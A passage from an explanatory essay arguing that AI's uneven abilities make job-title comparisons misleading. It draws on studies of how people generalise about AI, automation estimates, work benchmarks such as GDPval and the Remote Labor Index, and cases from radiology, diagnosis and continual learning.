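Judging whether an index of 1.50 is unusual also requires knowing how uneven individual people's scores are. If scores on two tests correlate at 0.5 among people and follow a normal distribution, the difference between a person's two z-scores has a standard deviation of 1. A gap as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, about 3, would then occur in roughly three people in a thousand, so a hiring manager might never interview someone with one.

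### The Unique Games Conjecture and the half-day task

The mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026 included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a formal version. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it that month in the blog post *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture had been a central open problem in theoretical computer science. It implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient method. In the same month, OpenAI's coding agents failed to finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks unaided.

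In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture about the unit distance problem. The problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1946, is to determine how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. According to Willison (2026), by 1 August an internal version of Astra had solved ten problems whose main result had not been improved for at least a decade, at a claimed cost of under $2,000 each. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, mentions that a friend had worked on one of the ten problems as a student.

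Proving the Unique Games Conjecture is work for a very senior researcher, and a half-day assignment is work for a junior one. If a new colleague had proved the conjecture, people would assume that they could also complete a half-day assignment. That assumption doesn't hold for OpenAI's AI, so no single job level describes it. An average of the levels would be misleading, because it would overstate how well the AI does half-day assignments and hide the fact that it proved the conjecture.

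However, the two results are not directly comparable. The internal model behind the proofs may be a different system from the agents that researchers use day to day. A proof also needs only one success in any number of attempts, whereas a success rate includes the failures. Willison noticed that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without a solution. A system with only a 1% chance of solving such a problem would have about a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts. The proof therefore shows how good the AI's best work is but is little evidence of its reliability. Even a 1% chance is far beyond any intern, though, so the contrast remains after allowing for the different ways of counting.

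The human analogy also may not predict success at the half-day tasks. Many brilliant theorists would do poor work on the code that serves a language model to its users, at least in their first week. But people would expect them to learn quickly, recognize when they didn't know enough, and ask for help.

Toner suggests several reasons why AI abilities might stay uneven. Two of them fit this case well, and neither has much to do with how difficult people find a task. First, developers can train a model intensively on tasks where success is easy to verify, such as formal proofs, but whether an experiment was worth running is much harder to score. Second, tasks differ in how easily someone can give the model everything relevant in writing. The statement of a conjecture fits on a page, but a half-day task inside a company may depend on out-of-date documents and on knowing which colleague to ask.

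### How people generalise about AI

Jaggedness matters mainly because people don't judge AI systems one task at a time. They probably couldn't, since nobody has time to test a system on everything. *Position* (2024), a paper criticising claims about AGI, quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues on why people generalise from humans instead: knowledge of humans is the "readily accessible base for induction about the properties of unknown agents".

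Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, set out to measure these generalisations. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and let them revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 benchmark tasks on subjects ranging from law and metabolism to logic puzzles. They use the term "human generalization function" for the rule by which people form a new expectation after seeing an answer.

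For most random pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. Seeing a model answer a question about a sitcom, for instance, has little effect on whether people expect it to do arithmetic. The changes that did occur were regular enough for BERT, a small language model, to predict. Given one pair of questions that changed people's beliefs and one that did not, BERT would rank them correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 60% for a baseline that used only whether the observed answer was right.

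The researchers then asked whether these expectations matched what eight language models could do. When they weighted right and wrong answers equally, larger models fitted people's expectations better, and GPT-4 fitted best, with a score of 0.569. When they penalised errors so heavily that a user would need to be 99% confident before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379, behind the much smaller Alpaca at 0.392. The gap is small, the models are old, and the expectations here are BERT's estimates of what people would believe. The direction is still plausible, because a model that gets more things right gives users more reason to trust it, including on things it gets wrong.

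Vafa and colleagues also give an example of how a better model can do worse in practice. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first model's limits will give it only arithmetic, and it will get everything right. A user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus will reasonably assume that it can do single-variable calculus, which is simpler. If that user gives it equal amounts of all three, it will get a third of the work wrong. A job title encourages the same assumption, because people assume that anyone who can do the advanced part of a job has mastered the basics.

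Vafa and colleagues measured which beliefs change. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested one explanation of how they change, which is that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They measured the difficulty of 414 questions from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and the ones they found hard.

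The researchers asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen human would perform, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT would. The second group expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, but its accuracy did not actually fall as the questions got harder. The drop they expected was about half as steep as the one people expected for humans, so they had not treated ChatGPT simply as a person. Participants lowered their expectations more after seeing ChatGPT fail an easy question than a hard one, and raised them more after seeing it succeed on a hard question than an easy one. This would be good reasoning about a human test-taker, but for ChatGPT the difficulty of the question carried almost no information.

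A smaller experiment tested whether people would learn better from experience. Participants assigned each of 60 tasks to either a human or an AI and saw the result each time. Humans succeeded 78% of the time on half the tasks and 23% on the other half, while the AI succeeded 66% of the time on both halves. The best policy was to divide the work, but 34% of participants ended up giving every task to the AI. When the researchers removed the AI's name, its typewriter-style replies and other human touches, that share fell to 15%, and the share who divided the work correctly rose from 55% to 73%. With fewer than 60 people in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. The researchers did not call the AI an intern, but a job title is at least as human a touch as a name.

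The opposite mistake is to infer from a strange error that an AI is generally incapable. In a field experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents real errors by Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. All the answers shown were useless, but some were understandable misreadings of the question and others were bizarre. In the researchers' hypothetical example, a parent asks which car seat to buy. Advice on where to install the seat would be an understandable error, and advice on baby food would be a bizarre one. Of the 451 participants who saw understandable errors, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of the 454 who saw bizarre ones. A human adviser who answered a question about car seats by recommending baby food would presumably have something badly wrong with them, and the parents appear to have drawn a similar conclusion about Dewey, which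 was in fact accurate most of the time.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected that errors on easy tasks would put people off more than errors on hard ones. They showed 577 American adults an AI tool attempting ten diagrams, with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that would earn them 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents with one error to 24 with three and 21 with five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made a difference of about one cent, which was not statistically significant.

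This is not a direct replication of the mathematics experiment, since it used a different task and measured money bid instead of stated belief. The result is also less of a contradiction than it seems, because the standard error was about one cent, which makes the data compatible with a true difference of up to three cents, roughly the effect of two additional errors. On a questionnaire about how useful they expected AI to be, participants did mark it down more after easy errors. An exploratory analysis suggested that the effect on bids might be confined to people who rarely follow news and other content about AI. In the 2023 mathematics experiment, fewer than a quarter of those predicting ChatGPT's performance said they had ever used it. Perhaps people project human difficulty onto AI less as they get used to it, though an exploratory finding is weak evidence for that.

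Anthis and colleagues also point out that calculators are extremely jagged by any measure, since they are superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, but they mislead nobody because everyone knows what they can do. Unevenness causes trouble when people expect something else, as they might if calculators were commonly called junior accountants.

Other experiments suggest that people expect an AI's abilities to be even more uniform than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 people answered trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics, and estimated how well either another person or an AI had done. The AI was as accurate as the human partners in each topic. Even among participants who saw the true scores after every round, those judging the AI expected its abilities in the four topics to be much more strongly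 correlated than did those judging a person. If this holds outside trivia, comparing AI with an intern might make some people's expectations slightly more accurate, since they know that interns have weak subjects.

People also carry their beliefs about an AI system from one kind of task to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used a simulated assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with a fixed accuracy for each. People who rated its accuracy ten percentage points higher at the end of one task expected it to be three or four points more accurate at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their beliefs only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so they were slow to correct a mistaken expectation.

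Teaching people where AI fails has had mixed results. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025), participants who learned about a model's failure patterns became better at predicting its mistakes in some subjects, including sociology and elementary mathematics, but worse in four others. Another approach is to change how the model is trained. In MIT IDE's *New Research Highlights the Psychology, Policy of AI and Algorithms* (2025), Raux proposes that developers give extra weight to avoiding the mistakes that lead people to the most damaging conclusions. This might make AI systems easier to predict by human standards, but removing only the embarrassing mistakes could leave users overconfident.

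Job titles also lead people to expect certain choices, such as caution with other people's data. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which people predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to human choices than to GPT-4o's. A reader who expects an AI intern to hesitate where a human intern would is probably making the same mistake.

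### Which inferences hold

An AI system's success at one task still gives some information about how well it will do at others. Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others too, largely because more computing power, more data and better training methods improve many abilities at once. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, beat its predecessor at both competition mathematics and visual puzzles. Biswas and colleagues treat carrying beliefs from one task to the next as irrational, and in their experiment it was, because they had fixed the accuracies in advance, but with real models it is sensible to do this to some extent.

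If two abilities are correlated across models, scores on one can be used to predict which models are better at the other. Describing a model by a job title, however, compares it with people. Suppose three models score 70, 80 and 90 on a coding test and 10, 20 and 30 on a test of research judgment, while a typical intern scores 60 on coding and 50 on judgment. The two tests correlate perfectly across the models, so ranking the models by coding score also ranks them correctly on judgment. But it would be wrong to infer that the models have better judgment than the intern because they code better, since all three score lower on judgment.

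It is reasonable to expect that a new model with much better coding scores will also be better at analysing experiments. A company choosing between two models can use a broad set of benchmarks as a guide even for work the benchmarks don't cover, provided it tests the winner on its own tasks. It is much riskier to infer from excellent coding that either model can do the rest of a programmer's work.

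A model's success at one task is better evidence that it can do a very similar task than that it can do the rest of a job, though it is weaker evidence than the same success would be for a person. Vafa and colleagues found that a version of Llama 2, a model from Meta, correctly tracked which players had swapped positions in a soccer match, then failed on an almost identical question. Current models are much more consistent than Llama 2, but a few varied examples are still better evidence than one.

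When most AI systems can do the tasks of a job, a failure can also be much more informative about a system's other abilities than a success. In the laboratory's example, systems with and without the ability to notice a bad experiment were equally likely to pass the coding test. Suppose instead that 38 of the 40 systems with the ability pass, and so do 45 of the 60 without it. A pass then raises the chance that a system has the ability only from 40% to 46%, while a fail lowers it to 12% (2 of 17).

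The inference in that example is sound because the figures describe AI systems. Someone who wants to know whether a system that does an intern's tasks can also notice a bad experiment should look at how often earlier AI systems that did those tasks could notice one. In practice, that record is short, many of the systems in it are closely related, and a new model may be more capable than any of them. The relationship will also weaken if developers start training their models specifically on the coding test, because more of the systems without the ability will then pass it and the 46% will fall back towards 40%.

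## Doing a job's tasks and doing the job

Testers could avoid guessing about an AI system's untested abilities by testing it on every task in a job description, but they would still have to decide how to combine the scores into a statement about the job. Economists have worked on a version of this problem for more than twenty years because they want to know which jobs computers will change. Their estimates have depended heavily on whether they counted occupations or individual workers.

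### The task approach

In 2003 the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane treated an occupation as a bundle of tasks. They argued that computers replace people at routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and help people with tasks that involve problem-solving or complex communication. A computer can therefore take over part of an occupation, such as most of a secretary's filing, while people still do the rest, such as calming an angry visitor.

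To use this approach, economists need a list of what people in each occupation do. Most use O*NET, a database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It divides about 1,000 occupations into roughly 19,000 tasks, and links the tasks to broader work activities that many occupations share. A researcher typically scores each task on whether AI can do it, weights the scores by how much each task matters to the occupation, and adds them up. If AI can do two tasks that take up 50% and 30% of a worker's time, but not a third that takes up 20%, the occupation scores 80%.

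The score depends on what counts as doing a task. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) classified 200,000 conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot by O*NET work activity, separately for the user's goal and the AI's action. In 40% of conversations, the goal and the action had no activity in common. For example, the chatbot might explain how a machine works to someone trying to repair it, which helps with the repair but doesn't show that the AI could do it.

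How much of a job AI appears able to do also depends on how finely the researcher divides the work. O*NET lists preparing tax returns of any complexity as a single task for tax preparers. Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, point out that this involves gathering the client's documents, computing taxable income, entering the data, reviewing the return, talking to the client and authorising the submission. A system might do the computation perfectly but have no legal power to authorise the submission, so a single yes or no for the whole task would be partly wrong either way. Dominski and colleagues therefore had a language model split O*NET's 19,281 tasks into 99,157 smaller ones. They then had three models rate how much time AI could save on each, whether AI could finish it to a professional standard without a person, and whether people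 kept an advantage, for instance because it required physical presence or trust.

### Why one study found 47% and another 9%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. They and a group of machine-learning researchers first labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as how much originality, persuasion or finger dexterity an occupation requires. They used the model to estimate a probability of automation for each of 702 occupations, and classed those above 70% as high risk.

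Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure at about 9%, both for the United States and on average across 21 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. They started with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, modelled how the risk varied with the tasks workers reported in an international survey, and calculated a new probability for each worker, keeping the 70% line. The two studies therefore differed mostly in whether they assumed that everyone with the same job title does the same work, and very little in what they assumed machines could do.

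Frey and Osborne gave the occupation of bookkeeping clerk, for example, a 98% chance of automation, which puts every bookkeeping clerk in the high-risk group. But Arntz and colleagues found that only 24% of these clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. If working with other people lowers a clerk's risk below the 70% threshold, only that 24% remain at high risk.

The 70% line exaggerates the difference. Suppose half of an occupation's workers have a 90% risk and the other half have a 60% risk. The average is 75%, so rating the occupation as a whole puts all of them at high risk, while rating each worker puts only half there. The expected number of automated jobs is the same either way. Rating individuals can also raise the number at high risk. If the risks are 90% and 40%, the average is 65%, which puts nobody at high risk, but half of the workers are above the line.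 In the actual estimates, the number fell because Frey and Osborne's method had placed many occupations near 0% or 100%, and using workers' own descriptions moved many people towards the middle.

Arntz and colleagues had the better evidence about what workers do, though a worker's report of how often they give presentations is only a rough guide to whether a machine could replace that worker. In 2018, Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini used the same survey with finer occupational categories and more countries, and arrived at 14%. These figures all estimate what was technically possible with the technology of the 2010s. They are not forecasts of job losses, although people often quoted the 47% as one.

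The claim that AI can do "a bookkeeper's job" may be true of a bookkeeper who works alone with a spreadsheet and false of one who spends half the week on the phone to suppliers. In surveys, AI researchers also forecast much later dates when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks.

### Reliability and speed across a whole job

Small error rates add up over a project, as in the earlier six-step example. An agent that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will complete only about 60% of projects (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), if the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the project. To complete 95% of projects, it would need to get each step right about 99.5% of the time, which is a tenth of the original error rate. The agent would then be much more useful, but its score on a test of single steps would have risen by less than five percentage points.

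On real projects, the completion rate is often higher than 60%. If the agent catches and repairs half of its mistakes, each step effectively succeeds 97.5% of the time, and the share of completed projects rises to 78%. The 60% figure is therefore reasonable only for an agent that never checks its work. Errors may also cluster. If all of them fall on the same 5% of projects, perhaps because the input files are unreadable, the agent will complete the other 95%.

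A different calculation applies to speed. Suppose AI speeds up 80% of a job tenfold. In a 40-hour week, 32 hours of work shrink to 3.2 hours and the other 8 hours stay as they were, for a total of 11.2 hours. The whole job runs about 3.6 times as fast. If *p* is the share of the job that AI speeds up and *s* is how many times faster that share becomes, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

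Even if AI did its share instantly, the remaining 8 hours would limit the overall speed-up to five times. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument in 1967 about computers with several processors. It implies that, past a certain point, doing more of the job matters more than doing the same part faster. Raising *s* from 10 to 100 increases the overall speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8, while keeping *s* at 10 and extending AI's share from 80% to 90% of the job increases it to 5.3.

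### Tests built from paid work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) presents OpenAI's benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations. These are the occupations that earn the most in total and consist mainly of computer work, within the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US economic output. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted for importance, were digital. Up to 40% of the work in an occupation could therefore be physical, and the benchmark does not cover that part.

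Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks, basing them on their own work. For example, an account manager at a medical equipment company might have to prepare a customer's quote from a price list. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's work with a professional's, without being told which was which, and chose the better one or declared a tie. The comparison takes judgment, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time.

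When Patwardhan and colleagues published the benchmark, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT‑5.5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reran the public tasks and rates models against one another on the Elo scale used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 ranks first on its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, with a rating of 1866. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the previous version of the scale put human experts at roughly 1000. If that still holds, experts' work would almost never beat Opus 5.5's.

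*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, most of them samples of past work bought from freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each comes with the client's brief, any files the freelancer received, and the finished product. One project is a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a voiceover, and others are floor plans, jewellery designs or music. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's and decide whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI's work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

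The best agent's rate was 2.5% in October 2025. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a rate of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, about six times as high. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Fable 5 also led Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. Anthropic has since released newer models, so the best possible score today is probably higher.

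| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks, 220 of them public | 240 projects, 10 of them public |
| Origin | Tasks that experts wrote for the test | Mostly past work for paying clients |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| GPT-5.5's score | 84.9% | 6.3% |

The same model matches or beats professionals on five out of six tasks in one test and fails fifteen out of sixteen projects in the other. The length of the work does not seem to explain the difference, even though errors have more chances to accumulate over 29 hours than over 7. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers and found that models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects got longer. Models still could not do some jobs that are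 quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or play-testing a game, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

The kind of output required is a better explanation for the low scores. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes them partly to AI models' general weakness at work that goes beyond text. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of this work because its designers needed projects that evaluators could look at or listen to in a web browser. They left out other work, such as back-end programming, that might have suited AI well. Software may also have held the agents back, because they worked on Linux, which does not run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, and had to use free alternatives. The Center for AI Safety has since given agents more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours for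 each project and a second AI to criticise the work, but most projects still fail.

A stricter standard on the Remote Labor Index probably doesn't explain much of the gap between its results and GDPval's. An AI's work can lose a GDPval comparison and still be usable. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing work, they judged just under half of it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. Many failures on the Remote Labor Index are much more basic. Mazeika and colleagues found that 36% of the agents' products were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files, and one video lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes.

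Some failures are also hard to see. For a project that called for renderings of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but an evaluator who opened its 3D model found it crude and untextured. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% passed by human evaluators, though it ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. This is a reason for caution about Opus 5.5's rating on GDPval, since Artificial Analysis also used an AI judge for its rerun.

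The gap between the two benchmarks therefore mostly reflects jaggedness across kinds of work, and is little evidence about how a task differs from a job. Neither benchmark tests a job, because on both the AI gets a complete brief at the start, works alone, and hands in one result. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their prompts to 42% of the original length, GPT-5 had to work out where to find data and how to approach the problem, and its results got worse. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with the client or working in a team. Even a whole project is a small part of a freelancer's work. The freelancers they recruited had completed an average of 89 earlier jobs on Upwork, and for each one they had to win the client, and probably agree a price and answer complaints.

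Brand and Burnham conclude that very high scores would mean people in these jobs spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as has happened to programmers.

GDPval provides real figures for how much the checking matters. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task, and GPT-5 was 90 times as fast, at about four and a half minutes. But a reviewer took 109 minutes to assess the result, and GPT-5's work beat the professional's only 39% of the time. If a professional tries GPT-5 once and does the task over whenever it falls short, the expected time is

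4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. Letting GPT-5 try again until it succeeds raises this to 1.39. The older GPT-4o, at 327 times human speed, would have slowed the professional down. With a success rate of 100%, the speed-up would still be less than fourfold as long as someone spent 109 minutes checking.

These estimates are probably too low for routine use. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that the professional throws away work that is only as good as their own, and did not count the time companies spend reviewing people's work. Reviewers also get faster with practice. But the calculation leaves out the cost of rare catastrophic mistakes that reviewers miss, such as a wrong diagnosis.

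### Radiology and diagnosis

Medicine has the longest record of predictions that AI would take over a particular job. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would be better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Ten years later, hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology residencies offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that radiologists' average income was $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. According to *The New York Times*, the Mayo Clinic had increased its radiology staff by 55% since Hinton's prediction, while also using AI widely. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016. He had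 meant only analysing images, and thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

For most of that decade AI could not do the task either, so the case doesn't cleanly separate tasks from jobs. Many of the products regulators approved looked for a single condition in a single type of scan, whereas a radiologist has to report whatever is in the image, including things nobody was looking for. Some products also performed worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training data.

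But even an AI that read images perfectly would not have replaced all radiologists. Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012, in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If AI had done the interpretation instantly and without checking, they would have worked about 1.6 times as fast (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56), and a 56% increase in the number of scans would have kept them all busy. Demand for scans has grown strongly. However, 36% is an average, and a radiologist who reads scans from home for several hospitals is much more exposed to automation than one who spends the day with patients and colleagues.

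Diagnosis is closer to what most people think a doctor does. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

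In a version of the research that Microsoft released in 2025, physicians could not look anything up and got only 20% of the journal's cases right. Critics could reasonably object that no doctor works that way. Access to reference materials probably explains part of the physicians' higher score in the other version, though the physicians and cases may also have differed. Even when physicians had that access, the AI's lead remained very large.

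The study shows that AI can now diagnose hard cases much better than generalist physicians when it can ask for information. This covers more of the job than an exam question does, because the system had to decide what to find out instead of being given all the relevant facts. The emergency cases are arguably more important than the journal's famous hard ones. A generalist would refer many of the journal's cases to a specialist, so a low score on them is weak evidence about everyday practice, but a generalist in an emergency department has to deal with whoever comes in.

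How the system would do with real patients, and with the rest of a physician's work, remains unknown. In a simulation, a request for an examination returns a written finding. In a clinic, somebody has to press on the patient's abdomen and interpret the reaction. Patients also forget symptoms, leave out embarrassing ones and describe them badly. The journal's cases all have a diagnosis worth publishing, while many people who visit a doctor have nothing seriously wrong with them, so the results don't measure how often the system would order unnecessary tests for healthy people. After making a diagnosis, a physician has to choose a treatment with the patient, notice if it isn't working, and take responsibility for the decision. These limits are not reasons to doubt the 83% figure. A hospital could use the system for diagnosis now and leave everything else to its physicians, although it would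 need to know how much of their time diagnosis takes.

### Reorganising the work

Tasks that AI can't do don't always keep a person in the job, because an employer can divide the work differently. Suppose a company has five bookkeepers, and AI takes over the same 80% of each one's work. Each bookkeeper still has one day's work a week that AI can't do. The company can give all five days to one bookkeeper and dismiss the other four, even though AI can't do the whole of any bookkeeper's job.

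A drop-in replacement for a worker makes automation easy for an employer, but employers can do without one if they are willing to rearrange the work. Supermarkets did this with self-checkout. The machines can't do a cashier's whole job, which includes helping confused customers, checking ages and noticing theft. Supermarkets had customers scan their own groceries and one employee look after several machines. Someone waiting for a machine that could replace a cashier would have missed the change.

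Rearranging isn't always possible, because the remaining day's work may depend on knowing particular customers, or all five bookkeepers may need to do theirs on the last day of the month. Cheaper bookkeeping may also bring in more business, and if the company's workload grew fivefold, it would need all five people again. Radiology departments had the same choice and ended up doing more scans rather than employing fewer radiologists.

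American labour market data suggest that employers may be adjusting to AI mainly by hiring fewer young people. Dominski and colleagues compared occupations by how much more of their work AI could do in 2026 than before chatbots arrived. Over the three years to mid-2026, the occupations where this share rose most did not lose employment overall, but the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the increase. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average office occupation and an average computer occupation. Unemployment among young people who had worked in these occupations did not rise, so the decline probably came from fewer people starting such jobs rather than from layoffs. Most of the decline was in clerical work and customer service. Programmers and other technical workers, whose tasks AI had learned to do best, accounted for little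 of it.

Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and their estimate fell by up to half when they accounted for how common remote work was in each occupation. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives another reason for doubt. Gan separates execution (producing a first version of something) from evaluation (judging whether it is correct and fit for use). Employers who hand execution to AI should need fewer people in occupations that consist mostly of execution. Employment in such white-collar occupations has grown more slowly than in others since 2012, but the trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

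Gan's distinction also suggests a problem that employers may notice only later. Junior workers learn to judge work partly by doing it badly and having someone correct them. A company that gives all its execution to AI still needs experienced people to evaluate the results, and may find in ten years that it has trained nobody to replace them. Gan notes that this prediction remains untested.

Reorganisation can also change the jobs themselves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 report with Upwork, found that clients were combining tasks in new ways when they hired freelancers, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. The Remote Labor Index tests AI on projects that clients ordered, mostly in the five years before its release. If clients now use AI for the simple parts and hire people for new combinations of the remaining tasks, an agent could score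 100% on those projects without being able to do the work freelancers are currently paid for.

Reorganizing work around a new technology usually takes time. When factories first replaced their steam engines with electric motors, they gained little, because they kept their machines lined up along the shafts that had carried the steam engine's power. The large gains came decades later, after owners had given each machine its own motor and rebuilt the factories around the flow of work. AI may spread faster, since a company can change its software more easily than its buildings. A new company can also plan its work around AI from the start and never create the old jobs.

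## What workers have that AI lacks, and the reverse

An employer who takes on an intern gets more than the tasks the intern finishes this week. The intern will know the company better next month, will probably ask before touching something that looks wrong, and may run the group in ten years. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure none of this. They also miss some advantages AI has over any human intern, such as the ability to work on a thousand problems at once, at any hour.

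### Learning on the job

In a June 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast website, Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI models were hard to use as workers mainly because they did not improve with practice. He had spent roughly a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help draft essays. He rated them five out of ten at these tasks, which he found impressive, but they stayed at five. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things for themselves and thinking about what the audience liked.

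Patel compared using a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A student makes one attempt, and at the first mistake the teacher sends the student away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker, but nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Patel granted that models learned within a session. After he had rewritten several bad paragraphs of a draft, the model's next suggestions were good, but what it had learned about his style was lost when the session ended. Some tools summarised long sessions to save part of what the model had learned, but Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would often undo an improvement they had worked out together because the summary left out the reason for it. He concluded that if AI progress stopped then, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

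Ethan Mollick had noticed the forgetting earlier. Willison (2024) quotes his advice to think of AI as an "infinitely patient new coworker" who starts each conversation with no memory of the last. Mollick suggested this to replace the intern analogy, which he thought made people use AI in very constrained ways. He thought the models of 2024 were probably already better than any intern an employer would hire, though weirder.

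In a reply to Patel's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned how much the forgetting mattered, because he thought most useful tasks exposed some other weakness first. The models of the time could not match a software engineer given three hours, usually because they got confused or managed the work badly, and better memory would not have fixed that. He guessed that further training on examples of Patel's preferences would solve the podcast problems, but nobody had turned this into an easy product. Models learned less than people from each piece of feedback and were worse at judging their own work, but Greenblatt saw both as differences of degree.

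Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, rejected the idea that AI companies were neglecting continual learning, which means improving from experience without losing earlier abilities. In a 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*), he called it "really the thing we're building". In his view, the excitement about language models since GPT-3 had always been about in-context learning, the ability to learn from whatever is in front of them, such as examples in a prompt. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, teaches it to do this more efficiently. He wanted AIs to join a company's Slack channels and pick up context there.

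The two positions differ partly over where a worker's experience has to be stored. It could be stored in a model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that new training can suddenly and completely overwrite old knowledge, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The alternative is to leave the weights alone and save notes or records that the model reads before its next task. Some researchers doubt that notes will be enough. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, describes deployed models as still "largely static" and proposes a sleep phase in which a model would absorb new facts. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*,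 he considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable".

### What the 2026 tests found

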